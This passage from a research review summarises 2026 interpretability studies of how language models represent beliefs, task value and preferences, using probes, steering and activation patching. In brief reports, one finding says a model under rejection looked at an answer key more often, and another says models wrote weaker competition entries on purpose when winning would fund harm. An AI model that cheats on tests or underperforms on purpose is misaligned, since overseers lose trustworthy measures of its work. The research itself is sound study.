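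The table gives a further reason for caution: at every grid size, the model's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map. If the model acted on the decoded map, the reverse should be true. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to choosing a single square each for the agent and the goal, when the maps spread each over several. On a conference poster, they report that the maps account for more of the moves when up to ten candidate squares count. Such a rise is hard to avoid, because every extra candidate gives a move another chance to be right. In the paper, they call a similar method "rather loose".

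### The gap between belief and action

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, examined three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B had walked into a wall. When asked separately whether that direction was blocked, the model correctly answered yes each time. Across 15 situations, its answers about neighbouring walls were all correct, while probes on its activations were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction. A separate question makes the model process the grid again, so its answer may draw on information that played no part in the move. Still, a probe can evidently miss a wall that the model can report.

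Okcu and colleagues also replaced the verdict of right or wrong with a measure of how much a move costs. For each decision, their probes give a probability q to every possible situation s, meaning the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They estimate the value of each situation, g(s), by inverse reinforcement learning from the model's own moves. The belief-action gap for a move a is

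R = max E_q[ g(T(s, a′)) ] − E_q[ g(T(s, a)) ], with the maximum taken over all moves a′.

Here T(s, a) is the situation that follows when the agent makes move a in situation s, and E_q is the average over the decoded probabilities. In an invented example from the paper, the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47. Moving up has the highest expected value of any move, 3.95, so the gap is 1.48. An agent that knew exactly where it was could expect 5.34. The difference of 1.39 between 3.95 and 5.34 is due to uncertainty about the agent's position, and choosing more consistently would not recover it.

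Across 3,194 decisions on one 9-by-9 grid, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. Okcu and colleagues infer that reasoning can bring moves into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more certain. This inference is weak because it relies on the estimated values. In new situations, those values predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning, when guessing would get 25%, and 45.2% after it. Because the values are estimated from the model's own moves, a better fit after reasoning would tend to shrink the gap by itself.

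Changes in belief also explain few of the model's changes in preferred move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. They compared 682 changes in its preferred move with its answers to six questions about the grid, the key and the door. At least one answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 cases. When the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers often stayed correct.

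### A plan of several moves

The Sokoban network stored its route square by square. Arghal and colleagues looked for a plan in GPT-OSS-20B by training a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens, either just before or just after reasoning. This decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so it cannot build a plausible route by basing each prediction on the one before. They trained it on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300 others.

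It predicted the next move correctly in 40% of cases from activations before reasoning and in 54% from those after. It predicted the next four moves in the right order in 13% of cases before and 9% after. Random guessing would get 25% for one move and 0.4% for four.

However, random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. If G lies below and to the right of the agent on an open grid, only two directions are useful. If the model chose between those two at random, someone who knew only the goal's general direction and guessed the same way would get four moves in a row right about 6% of the time. Real routes also tend to run straight, which makes them easier to guess. And because the decoder has four layers, it could work out part of a route from rough positions. The 13% result therefore shows that the activations carry some information about later moves, but perhaps little more than the general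 direction of the goal.

The decoder's 54% also understates how settled the next move is. In the experiment with interruptions, the model's forced choice at the last point tested matched its eventual move in all 1,276 decisions. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

### Patching one layer or all of them

To test whether the readable map affects the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-wide grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was correct in both grids of a pair, and they kept only pairs in which the model moved correctly in each grid. They then copied activations from one run into the other at an early, a middle or a late layer. They did this at the tokens for the whole grid, the tokens for only the changed squares, and the tokens just before and just after the reasoning.

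None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the model's move, but patching all layers at once always did. When both grids required the same move, patching left it unchanged in all 144 trials, so the procedure did not simply disrupt the model.

Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the relevant information is spread across layers. The success with all layers only weakly supports the decoded map, because replacing everything the model has computed at the grid's tokens is close to giving it the other grid as input. The failures are also ambiguous because a patch at a middle layer, for instance, cannot change what other tokens have already taken from the grid in earlier layers. It remains unproved that the model uses the decoded map or plan to choose its moves. In the maze-solving network, by contrast, changing a single activation often redirected the mouse.

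Narrower interventions have worked in other sequence models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) patched activations from one input into another while the language model Qwen2.5-7B did spatial tasks. This shifted the model's answers towards the path from the first input, most strongly at layers 14 to 18. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch to predict the moves of agents that visit coloured squares in a set order. Linear probes could read the agent's current target from the middle layers onward. The researchers then trained a linear adjustment to the residual stream for each target, and switching these on in the right order made the network complete new, longer tasks. The adjustments worked best near the middle of the network, although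 the targets remained readable up to the end. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between reading and steering in larger models, so the three layers that Arghal and colleagues chose may not have been the best places to intervene.

Much of GPT-OSS-20B's decision seems to pass through its written reasoning, which the model can reread at every layer. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the grid. Adding a single sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its preferred move. The preferred move changed in 62.5% of cases where the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, and in every case where that probability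 was below 0.7. Steering the activations of the last twelve reasoning tokens produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random vector of the same size. Replacing those activations entirely, at the most effective layer tested, produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

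## How a language model tracks whether its task is going well

While GPT-OSS-20B reasoned about a step on the grid, its preferred move sometimes changed. A language model working on a long problem often faces a similar choice between continuing with its current approach and trying another. An estimate of how likely the current approach is to succeed would help. Many game-playing agents get this estimate from their critic. Language models usually have no critic, but two studies from 2026 found activations that seem to carry similar information.

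### Value and temporal-difference error

The value function V(s) gives the expected reward from each situation s under the agent's policy. If a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the value of a half-finished solution is the probability that the agent will finish it correctly. An agent can learn these values by waiting for the result each time. Sutton, who gave the first formal results on temporal-difference methods in 1988, showed how it can learn from the changes between successive predictions instead. The temporal-difference error (TD error) of a step is

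δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the situation before the step, s′ the situation after it, r any reward the step brings, and γ the discount on later rewards. Here is an invented example of an agent solving a maths problem in three steps, with γ = 1.

| Step | Value before | Value after, or final reward | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a promising substitution | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Gets stuck in the algebra | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
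| Finds a way through and answers correctly | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 |

Value measures how well things are going, and the TD error measures whether they have just turned out better or worse than expected. The agent learns by moving each estimate a little in the direction of the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the starting point rises from 0.50 to 0.53 as soon as it finds the substitution, long before it knows the result. The three errors add up to 0.5, which is the final reward minus the first estimate. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* derives the general form of this sum, which is exact if the estimates don't change along the way.

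### A guessing game with a hidden criterion

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for an estimate of value in Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba language model with about 8 billion weights. The researchers needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations. In each one, an assistant rewrites a series of paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash or naming a musical instrument. It gets up to five attempts per paragraph and receives +1 or −1 after each. Between the second and sixth paragraphs, it works out the criterion, and from then on it succeeds on the first attempt. Claude wrote the assistant's turns in Qwen's style because the conversations were noisy when a model actually attempted the task.

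Suppose the criterion is a dash, and the assistant, having just discovered this, turns "I just ate a sandwich" into "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The paragraph meets the criterion once the dash is there. Jiang and colleagues ran Qwen on the conversation, averaged its activations over the words after the dash, and subtracted the average over the words before it. The value axis is the mean of these differences:

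v = (1/N) Σ (h̄_after − h̄_before),

where N is the number of conversations and each h̄ is an average activation at one layer. The user has not yet responded to the paragraph, so the difference is not simply the effect of reading "+1". To score a new text, the researchers take the cosine between v and the activation at each token, which runs from −1 to 1, and average the results.

Jiang and colleagues tested the axis on 25 criteria not used to build it. At layers 21 and 22, text from after the success scored higher than text from before it with a probability above 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This result isn't decisive, because the words after the success always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that only marked later positions could also do well. The vocabulary that the axis promotes is also ambiguous. The researchers point to Chinese expressions for "go further" and "bonus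 points" among the top 30 tokens, but the top two mean "other issues" and "omission". Tests on other kinds of task are therefore more informative.

### Competition mathematics and code

Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen 455 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. The axis gave a higher reading on "yes" than on "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the axis does not simply respond to agreement. The reading just before the reply also separated problems on which Qwen mostly answered "yes" from the others, with a score above 0.75 on the same scale as before.

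They also generated ten solutions to each problem, 4,550 in total. They counted a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" as backtracking, and 1,584 solutions contained one. Solutions with backtracking had lower readings on average than those without, even when compared at the same point in the text. The reading dropped sharply just before the phrase, so the drop was not a reaction to the phrase.

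The researchers took correct solutions to 225 programming problems and damaged them in four ways. On average, the correct version scored higher than each kind of damaged version. The difference was largest when they shuffled the lines (1.05 standard deviations) and next largest when they replaced the variable names with single letters (0.69). Logical bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct code. This order doesn't fit an estimate of success very well, because single-letter names lowered the score more than bugs did, even though they don't stop a program from working. The score may partly reflect how normal the code looks.

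Steering worked as expected in both directions. When Jiang and colleagues added the axis to the activations at layer 21, Qwen more often predicted that a half-finished solution would turn out correct, and it backtracked less. Subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. In programming, adding the axis produced shorter solutions with fewer comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds), and subtracting it produced long, rambling comments.

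Greater confidence does not necessarily make Qwen more accurate. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a program that decides whether sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Sorting "ba" gives "ab", but all three sample programs, written with Qwen steered up, steered down and unsteered, would classify this as impossible. Steering changed how much Qwen explained but did not correct the mistake.

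### Favoured words

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether training can change what the axis responds to. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3-8B, each to pick one item, such as "accordion", from a short list. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. After training, the versions picked their item 88% of the time, up from 27%.

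The researchers then placed each option in turn in the assistant's answer and took a reading along the axis. The favoured word had the highest reading in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% after it. This share rose in 44 of the 50 versions, although nothing in the training referred to the axis. The increase is much smaller than the change in behaviour. The trained versions nearly always chose the favoured word, yet another option had a higher reading in almost two-thirds of trials, so most of what makes them choose it must be something other than the axis.

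The training also affected unrelated work. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of the versions to use their favoured word when naming variables in the 225 programming problems. The versions wrote fewer lines, comments and type hints, as Qwen did when steered upward, while other words made little difference. For example, a version trained to favour "vase" solved a problem about ants on a plank without comments when it used that word, but first explained its reasoning in comments when it had to use "candle". Versions trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it.

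### Expected success and desirability

A student may be sure of passing an exam she considers pointless and doubtful about passing one she needs for medical school. Expecting success differs from wanting it, and a number called "value" could represent either. Jiang and colleagues ran two checks to find out which one the axis tracks.

In the assistant's own answer, the favoured word ranked highest on the axis in 24.1% of trials before training and 35.9% after it, across ten of the trained versions. In the user's list of options, measured before the assistant had committed to one, the figure for the same versions rose only from 19.3% to 20.2%. If the axis measured desirability, the favoured word should score high wherever it appears.

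They also steered the original model along the value axis at the tokens of a single option in the prompt. Adding the axis did not make Qwen pick that option more often. Qwen picked it about 38% of the time with almost no steering, and less often with strong steering in either direction. The value axis therefore tracks confidence in what the assistant is already doing, and a high reading does not mean the model finds an option attractive.

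The value axis evaluates the progress of an attempt, but a different direction, the "boundary axis", came closer to representing desirability. It contrasts the paragraph in which the assistant first meets the criterion, before any +1, with the next paragraph, after the +1. Steering an option along this axis raised the rate at which Qwen picked that option from 37.7% to 44.1%, and training raised the axis's reading on favoured words in both the prompt and the answer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the axis encodes how good something is, in the sense of how likely it is to earn the user's approval. The effect on choices is modest, but the contrast is useful to anyone looking for a model's preferences, which other researchers have sought in a separate "preference vector".

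### Value neurons

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) used probes to study the same question. It defines value as the probability that a model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the current point. The researchers trained a small non-linear probe to predict this value from one layer's activations. Training pushed each prediction towards the next one and the last prediction towards the actual result, so the probe itself learned from temporal-difference (TD) errors.

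Xu and colleagues then removed the entries of the activation that mattered least to the probe, judging each entry by the total size of the weights attached to it. With less than 1% of the entries left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining entries, each of which is one number in the residual stream, "value neurons".

These predictions are only moderately good before a model has written any of its answer. Across four small models and two benchmarks, the value neurons gave a higher score to a question the model went on to answer correctly than to one it went on to answer incorrectly in 67% of comparisons. The figure was 52% for the model's own stated confidence and 62% for question length alone. For one model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. At the end of the response, the figure for value neurons was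 mostly above 80%.

To test whether the model depends on these entries, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. They used a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 that solved 75.2% of 500 maths problems when intact. As controls, they zeroed the same number of entries chosen at random, by a probe for predicting the next token, or by Wanda, a method for finding the most important parts of a network.

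| Layer changed | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy by 40.2 percentage points on school maths problems and by 16 on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3 on the other. Based on these results, Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

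Losing an estimate of how well the task is going does not easily explain this much damage. The Atari agents chose their moves without using their critic's estimates. A language model that lost only this estimate might persist with bad approaches or abandon good ones, but it should still solve easy problems. The fall from 75.2% to 1.2% suggests that the deleted entries also carry something the reasoning requires. Factual recall may have survived because an answer takes only a few words, while one error can ruin a long solution.

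Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that some of the selected neurons may have unusually large activations. Zeroing neurons chosen by four existing methods for finding such outliers lowered scores much less, by at most 11.4 points on any of the three reasoning tests. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

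The value neurons do not seem to come from reinforcement learning. The top 1% in the original Qwen 2.5 model overlapped by about 44% with the top 1% in two versions trained further on rewards, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

### Dopamine neurons and the brain

Xu and colleagues also looked for entries that track the TD error. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it several times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct endings estimates the value at that point, and the change from one paragraph to the next gives the TD error. They trained a second probe to predict this error from the paragraph's average activations, using only paragraphs that changed the estimate by more than 0.3, and pruned it in the same way. They call the surviving entries "dopamine neurons".

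One of these, entry 1,517 in layer 5 of a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model, rose when the model found a key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and fell when it made a mistake in a problem it had seemed likely to solve. These are selected examples. In the 7-billion-weight model, the average correlation between predicted and estimated errors across all layers was only 0.28, where 1 would be perfect. The probe was still useful for choosing between possible next paragraphs. Across three models, using it to pick the best of four candidates solved 72.3% of the maths problems, compared with 66.1% for picking at random and 67.3% for using the model's own estimate of whether each candidate was correct.

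The name comes from an experiment on monkeys published in 1997. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes how a light came on before the monkey received some juice. At first, the monkey's dopamine cells fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. TD errors show the same pattern. Unexpected juice produces a positive error, as does the light once it predicts juice, and missing juice produces a negative error.

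Neuroscientists now disagree about how much of the dopamine system the prediction-error theory explains. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) call it one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". The Transmitter reports that some dopamine cells respond to threats, movements or novelty. Some researchers want to extend the theory to cover these findings, and others want to replace it.

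Even if the theory is right about brains, the comparison with language models is limited. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which dopamine is a teaching signal that updates the brain's predictions of reward. A language model's weights stay fixed while it answers, so a peak in entry 1,517 causes no lasting learning. The entries also resemble dopamine cells partly because Xu and colleagues selected them for predicting TD errors. They acknowledge that the names are an analogy of computational role and do not establish a biological correspondence.

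### Success at a goal or general confidence

Both studies might have found a representation of general confidence, which need not refer to any goal. Some readings on the value axis fit this interpretation. Jiang and colleagues scored 57,432 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Questions such as "is Taiwan China?" scored lowest, but so did a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of Swan Lake, which is not a hard task. In the highest-scoring quarter, 33% of prompts asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with almost none in the lowest quarter. The axis may partly reflect how clearly a request defines a good answer. The readings on one-letter variable names and favoured words also seem to have little to do with the chance of solving the problem.

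A model's confidence in its first word does not explain the value neurons, because the probability it gave that word was no better than chance at predicting whether its answer would be right. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) rewarded and punished language models in a maze made of emotionally neutral symbols, then compared the activations on rewarded and punished paths. Steering along the punishment direction caused negative self-reports, refusals, uncertainty and excessive backtracking, even in models that had no maze training. The axis also separated right from wrong answers given with similar confidence. They conclude that it is an existing estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals, which they call functional welfare, but they do not claim that the system experiences anything.

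Most of the evidence that such states shape behaviour comes from steering. The survey in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) finds that ordinary inputs also produce these states, but more weakly and less consistently. In the paper's own experiment, simply rejecting the answers of Google's Gemma 3 27B made it express more frustration and raised the rate at which it looked at an answer key by 38 percentage points.

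It is also unclear whether the value axis and the value neurons belong to the same mechanism. The axis takes shape only after layer 13 of Qwen3-8B, while deleting value neurons did the most damage in layers 2 to 5 of an older model. To test whether the axis tracks success or confidence, Qwen could read the same paragraph in two versions of the guessing game, one in which a dash earns +1 and one in which it earns −1. An estimate of success should rise after the dash in the first version and fall in the second, whereas general confidence in the writing would give the same reading in both.

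## How language models represent which tasks they prefer

The value axis responds to an attempt already under way. Choosing what to attempt requires different information, because a model choosing between writing a poem and solving an algebra problem must pick before making progress on either. Language models make such choices consistently enough for researchers to fit utilities to them. In 2026, one team looked for those utilities in the activations of two models.

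### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a language model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Because answers vary, they asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times in each order.

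They then treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that the model chooses outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A fitting procedure finds the values of μ and σ that best match all the recorded choices.

Here is an invented example with three options: a kayak, a horse and $10. To keep the arithmetic simple, each variance σ² is ½, so the square root equals 1. The fitted means are 1.0 for the kayak, 0.5 for the horse and 0 for the $10.

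| Pair | Model chooses the first option | Difference in means | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak or horse | 69% | 0.5 | Φ(0.5) = 69% |
| Horse or $10 | 69% | 0.5 | Φ(0.5) = 69% |
| Kayak or $10 | 84% | 1.0 | Φ(1.0) = 84% |

The top two rows are enough to determine the three means, so the bottom row tests the fit. If the model had instead preferred the $10 to the kayak 69% of the time, its preferences would have formed a cycle, and the best-fitting means would all have been equal, predicting 50% for every pair. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices follow a single ranking. Only differences between the means matter, so the zero on this scale is arbitrary.

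Mazeika and colleagues fitted such utilities to 23 models, the newest from 2024. In models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test, the utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately and circular preferences were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a circle. These models also gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

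Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations while it read the description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The researchers concluded that the models represent utility internally. However, the probes might have detected what an outcome was about rather than how much the model favoured it. The researchers also did not edit the activations to test whether the model used the information the probes detected.

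### Objections to the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the fitted utilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparisons between countries on a five-point scale that included "No preference". GPT-4o chose that answer for every pair of countries, but it again favoured some countries over others when the option was removed.

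The forced answers carry some information, since utilities fitted to some of them predict others. But a model may choose consistently without preferring either option, just as a voter who considers two candidates equally good may still pick the same one whenever voting is compulsory. Training may also have taught the model to give the neutral answer when asked about the worth of human lives. Even so, a preference that disappears when the model can abstain is poor evidence that it would sacrifice ten people for one.

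The order of the options matters too. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders did make the utilities fit better. But a bias towards "A" strong enough to override weak preferences would produce the same three results, and averaging would then hide those preferences. The utilities were more robust to changes in wording, correlating strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and different labels for the options.

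Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the ranking extends to slightly altered outcomes. They wrote seven versions of outcomes from Mazeika's list, with one relevant property growing steadily stronger from version to version, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers more of the property should choose version five at least as often as version four when each is compared with the same outcome. On average, only 59.5% of the resulting seven-point curves rose or stayed level at every step.

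When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time. The curve test is strict, since a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 counts as a failure, and most dips were small. But scores did not rise with capability. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 58.6%. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, with the smallest going from 25.3% to 58.2%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Utilities fitted to forced choices therefore seem to capture a model's broad ranking better than its finer distinctions.

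### Choosing a task and working for an outcome

A model choosing between two imaginary outcomes doesn't have to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two real tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Several models strongly favoured either the first or the second option because of its position, so the researchers estimated and removed this bias. They still found that more capable models had stronger and less circular preferences, in line with Mazeika's result.

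The models nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. They avoided ethical judgements, product recommendations and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. Wang and colleagues argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

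Models do not necessarily work harder for outcomes they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who did not know what the sponsor had promised compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries for outcomes it ranked low. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

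The models could write better entries. When the prompt simply urged them to make an effort, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without the appeal. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but the promise had some effect, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent ranking of outcomes does not show that the top ones motivate it. In the terms used earlier, the models valued outcomes without pursuing them, at least in this setting.

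### A vector that predicts choices between tasks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an evaluative representation behind a model's choices between tasks. They set three conditions for calling a direction in the activations evaluative. The direction must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, the activation along it must change when the model's evaluation changes, and steering along it must change what the model chooses.

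They studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, which have 27 and 122 billion weights. They collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources, including real chatbot requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each model chose which of two tasks to complete, and the researchers fitted utilities to the choices using Mazeika's method. They then trained a linear probe,

û = w · x + b,

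where x is the activation at the marker that ends the user's message, û is the predicted utility of the task in that message, and b is a constant. The weights w form the "preference vector". The researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust its settings and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. When the researchers excluded a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, from the training data and tested on it, the correlations were 0.834 for Gemma and 0.872 for Qwen.

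A probe could also score well by registering only what a task is about. If a model likes coding and dislikes harmful requests, the topic alone is enough to predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that converts text into a list of numbers representing its content. The encoder was not the model making the choices, so a probe on it should mostly reflect what the tasks are about. The preference vector predicted the utilities better than this second probe in both models, and by a wider margin on unfamiliar topics. This is evidence that the vector represents how the model evaluates tasks, but it is not conclusive, because the encoder is much smaller than either model and may represent the tasks less well.

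### Changing what the model prefers

A stronger test is to keep the task the same and change the preference. When the researchers added "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt, the vector's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when they gave a model conflicting preferences, for example by telling it that it loved cheese but found maths tedious and then offering it a maths problem about cheese.

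In another test, the prompt contained a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence changed, describing the character as either fascinated or bored by a subject. Among 50 tasks, the one that matched the subject had the largest difference in score between the two versions in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

One test used an "evil" persona, created by a prompt describing a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic. For every task, they inserted a completed answer into the assistant's turn and read the preference vector at the end of the answer. They repeated this with the encoder, which also received the whole conversation, including the persona prompt. The table gives the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

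| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones on the preference vector with the default assistant, but lower with the evil persona, although the tasks and answers were the same.

The baseline matters because a persona prompt, such as a speech in praise of cruelty, changes the text as well as the preference, and a probe that only describes text could respond to that difference. The encoder's scores did move in the same direction, so the text alone may explain part of the effect, but the scores did not change sign. They could have, since a prompt telling the model to lie reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements. A further control, a persona called Aura who believes she has an inner life, narrowed the gap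 between harmful and harmless tasks but did not reverse it.

The clean reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the inserted answer. When the researchers read the vector at the end of the user's message, or used Qwen, the evil persona shrank the gap without reversing it. The cheese and biography tests still give the second condition good support in both models.

### Steering the choice

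Researchers could read the cheese's location from the maze-solving network's cheese channels, but not how strongly the cheese attracted the mouse. A preference vector should control the strength of the attraction. To test this, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks at a time. At layer 23, they added the vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. They used 150 pairs, each in both orders.

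Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when steered strongly against it and about 99% of the time when steered strongly towards it. The steering vector was only 6% as large as the average activation at that layer, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering a single task worked less well. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could stop Gemma from choosing it, but adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because Gemma already valued most harmless tasks highly.

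This causal result comes from one model, Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs on Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better than on Gemma, but steering changed the rate of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Much stronger steering did not increase the effect. This may be because Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in models of this type. But Qwen may also make its choices in some other way, in which case its preference vector meets the predictive condition but not the causal one.

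Even Gemma can choose without the vector, although the vector can control its choices. When the researchers removed the vector from the activations throughout the text, Gemma made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction disturbed the choices more. Gilg and colleagues also found other directions that predicted utilities on familiar kinds of task, though only the original vector predicted them well on new topics. They therefore describe it as a preference vector rather than the only one.

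The researchers used activation patching to trace where the decision goes next. They ran Gemma on a pair of tasks in one order and copied the activation at the end of the message into a run with the order reversed. Copying it at layers 28 to 34 changed the choice more than half the time, but copying it at layer 35 or later almost never did. In a smaller set of tests, the copied activation changed the choice in about 84% of cases when both prompts contained the same tasks and about 31% when the second prompt contained unrelated tasks. The activation therefore carries information about both which position to choose and the particular task.

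### Whose preferences are these?

A language model can play many characters, and a vector found in its default persona might be specific to that persona. Gilg and colleagues compared the default assistant with six personas created by prompts: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character and Aura. They fitted separate utilities to the choices Gemma made as each persona.

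The assistant's vector predicts other personas' preferences better than the assistant's own utilities do, which suggests that it records more than the assistant's tastes. The assistant's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the evil persona's, while the assistant's vector, applied to activations from the evil persona, achieved +0.243. The researchers trained a probe for each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the training persona's utilities. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the other personas' choices, from about 5% to about 95% on average.

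The personas' representations of preference therefore overlap only partly. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The probes' predictions also reflected the preferences of the persona they came from. When the researchers applied one non-default persona's probe to another's activations, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and 0.43 with the second's.

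Some writers think of all personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent. If that agent had its own preferences, probes from different personas might all partly reflect them. The researchers looked for this shared influence, with the default assistant's preferences as the obvious candidate. After they accounted for the preferences of both personas in each comparison, what remained most resembled the mathematician's utilities, with the assistant's, the strategist's and Aura's close behind. They found no clear sign of preferences independent of persona. The search could only detect preferences similar to those of one of the seven personas, so it does not rule out an underlying set unlike any of them.

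Probes gave mixed results on personas created by further training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the default model's probe beat the baseline for all 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen, the default probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the default assistant's preferences. A probe that works on a prompted character may therefore predict poorly when training has changed the model's character.

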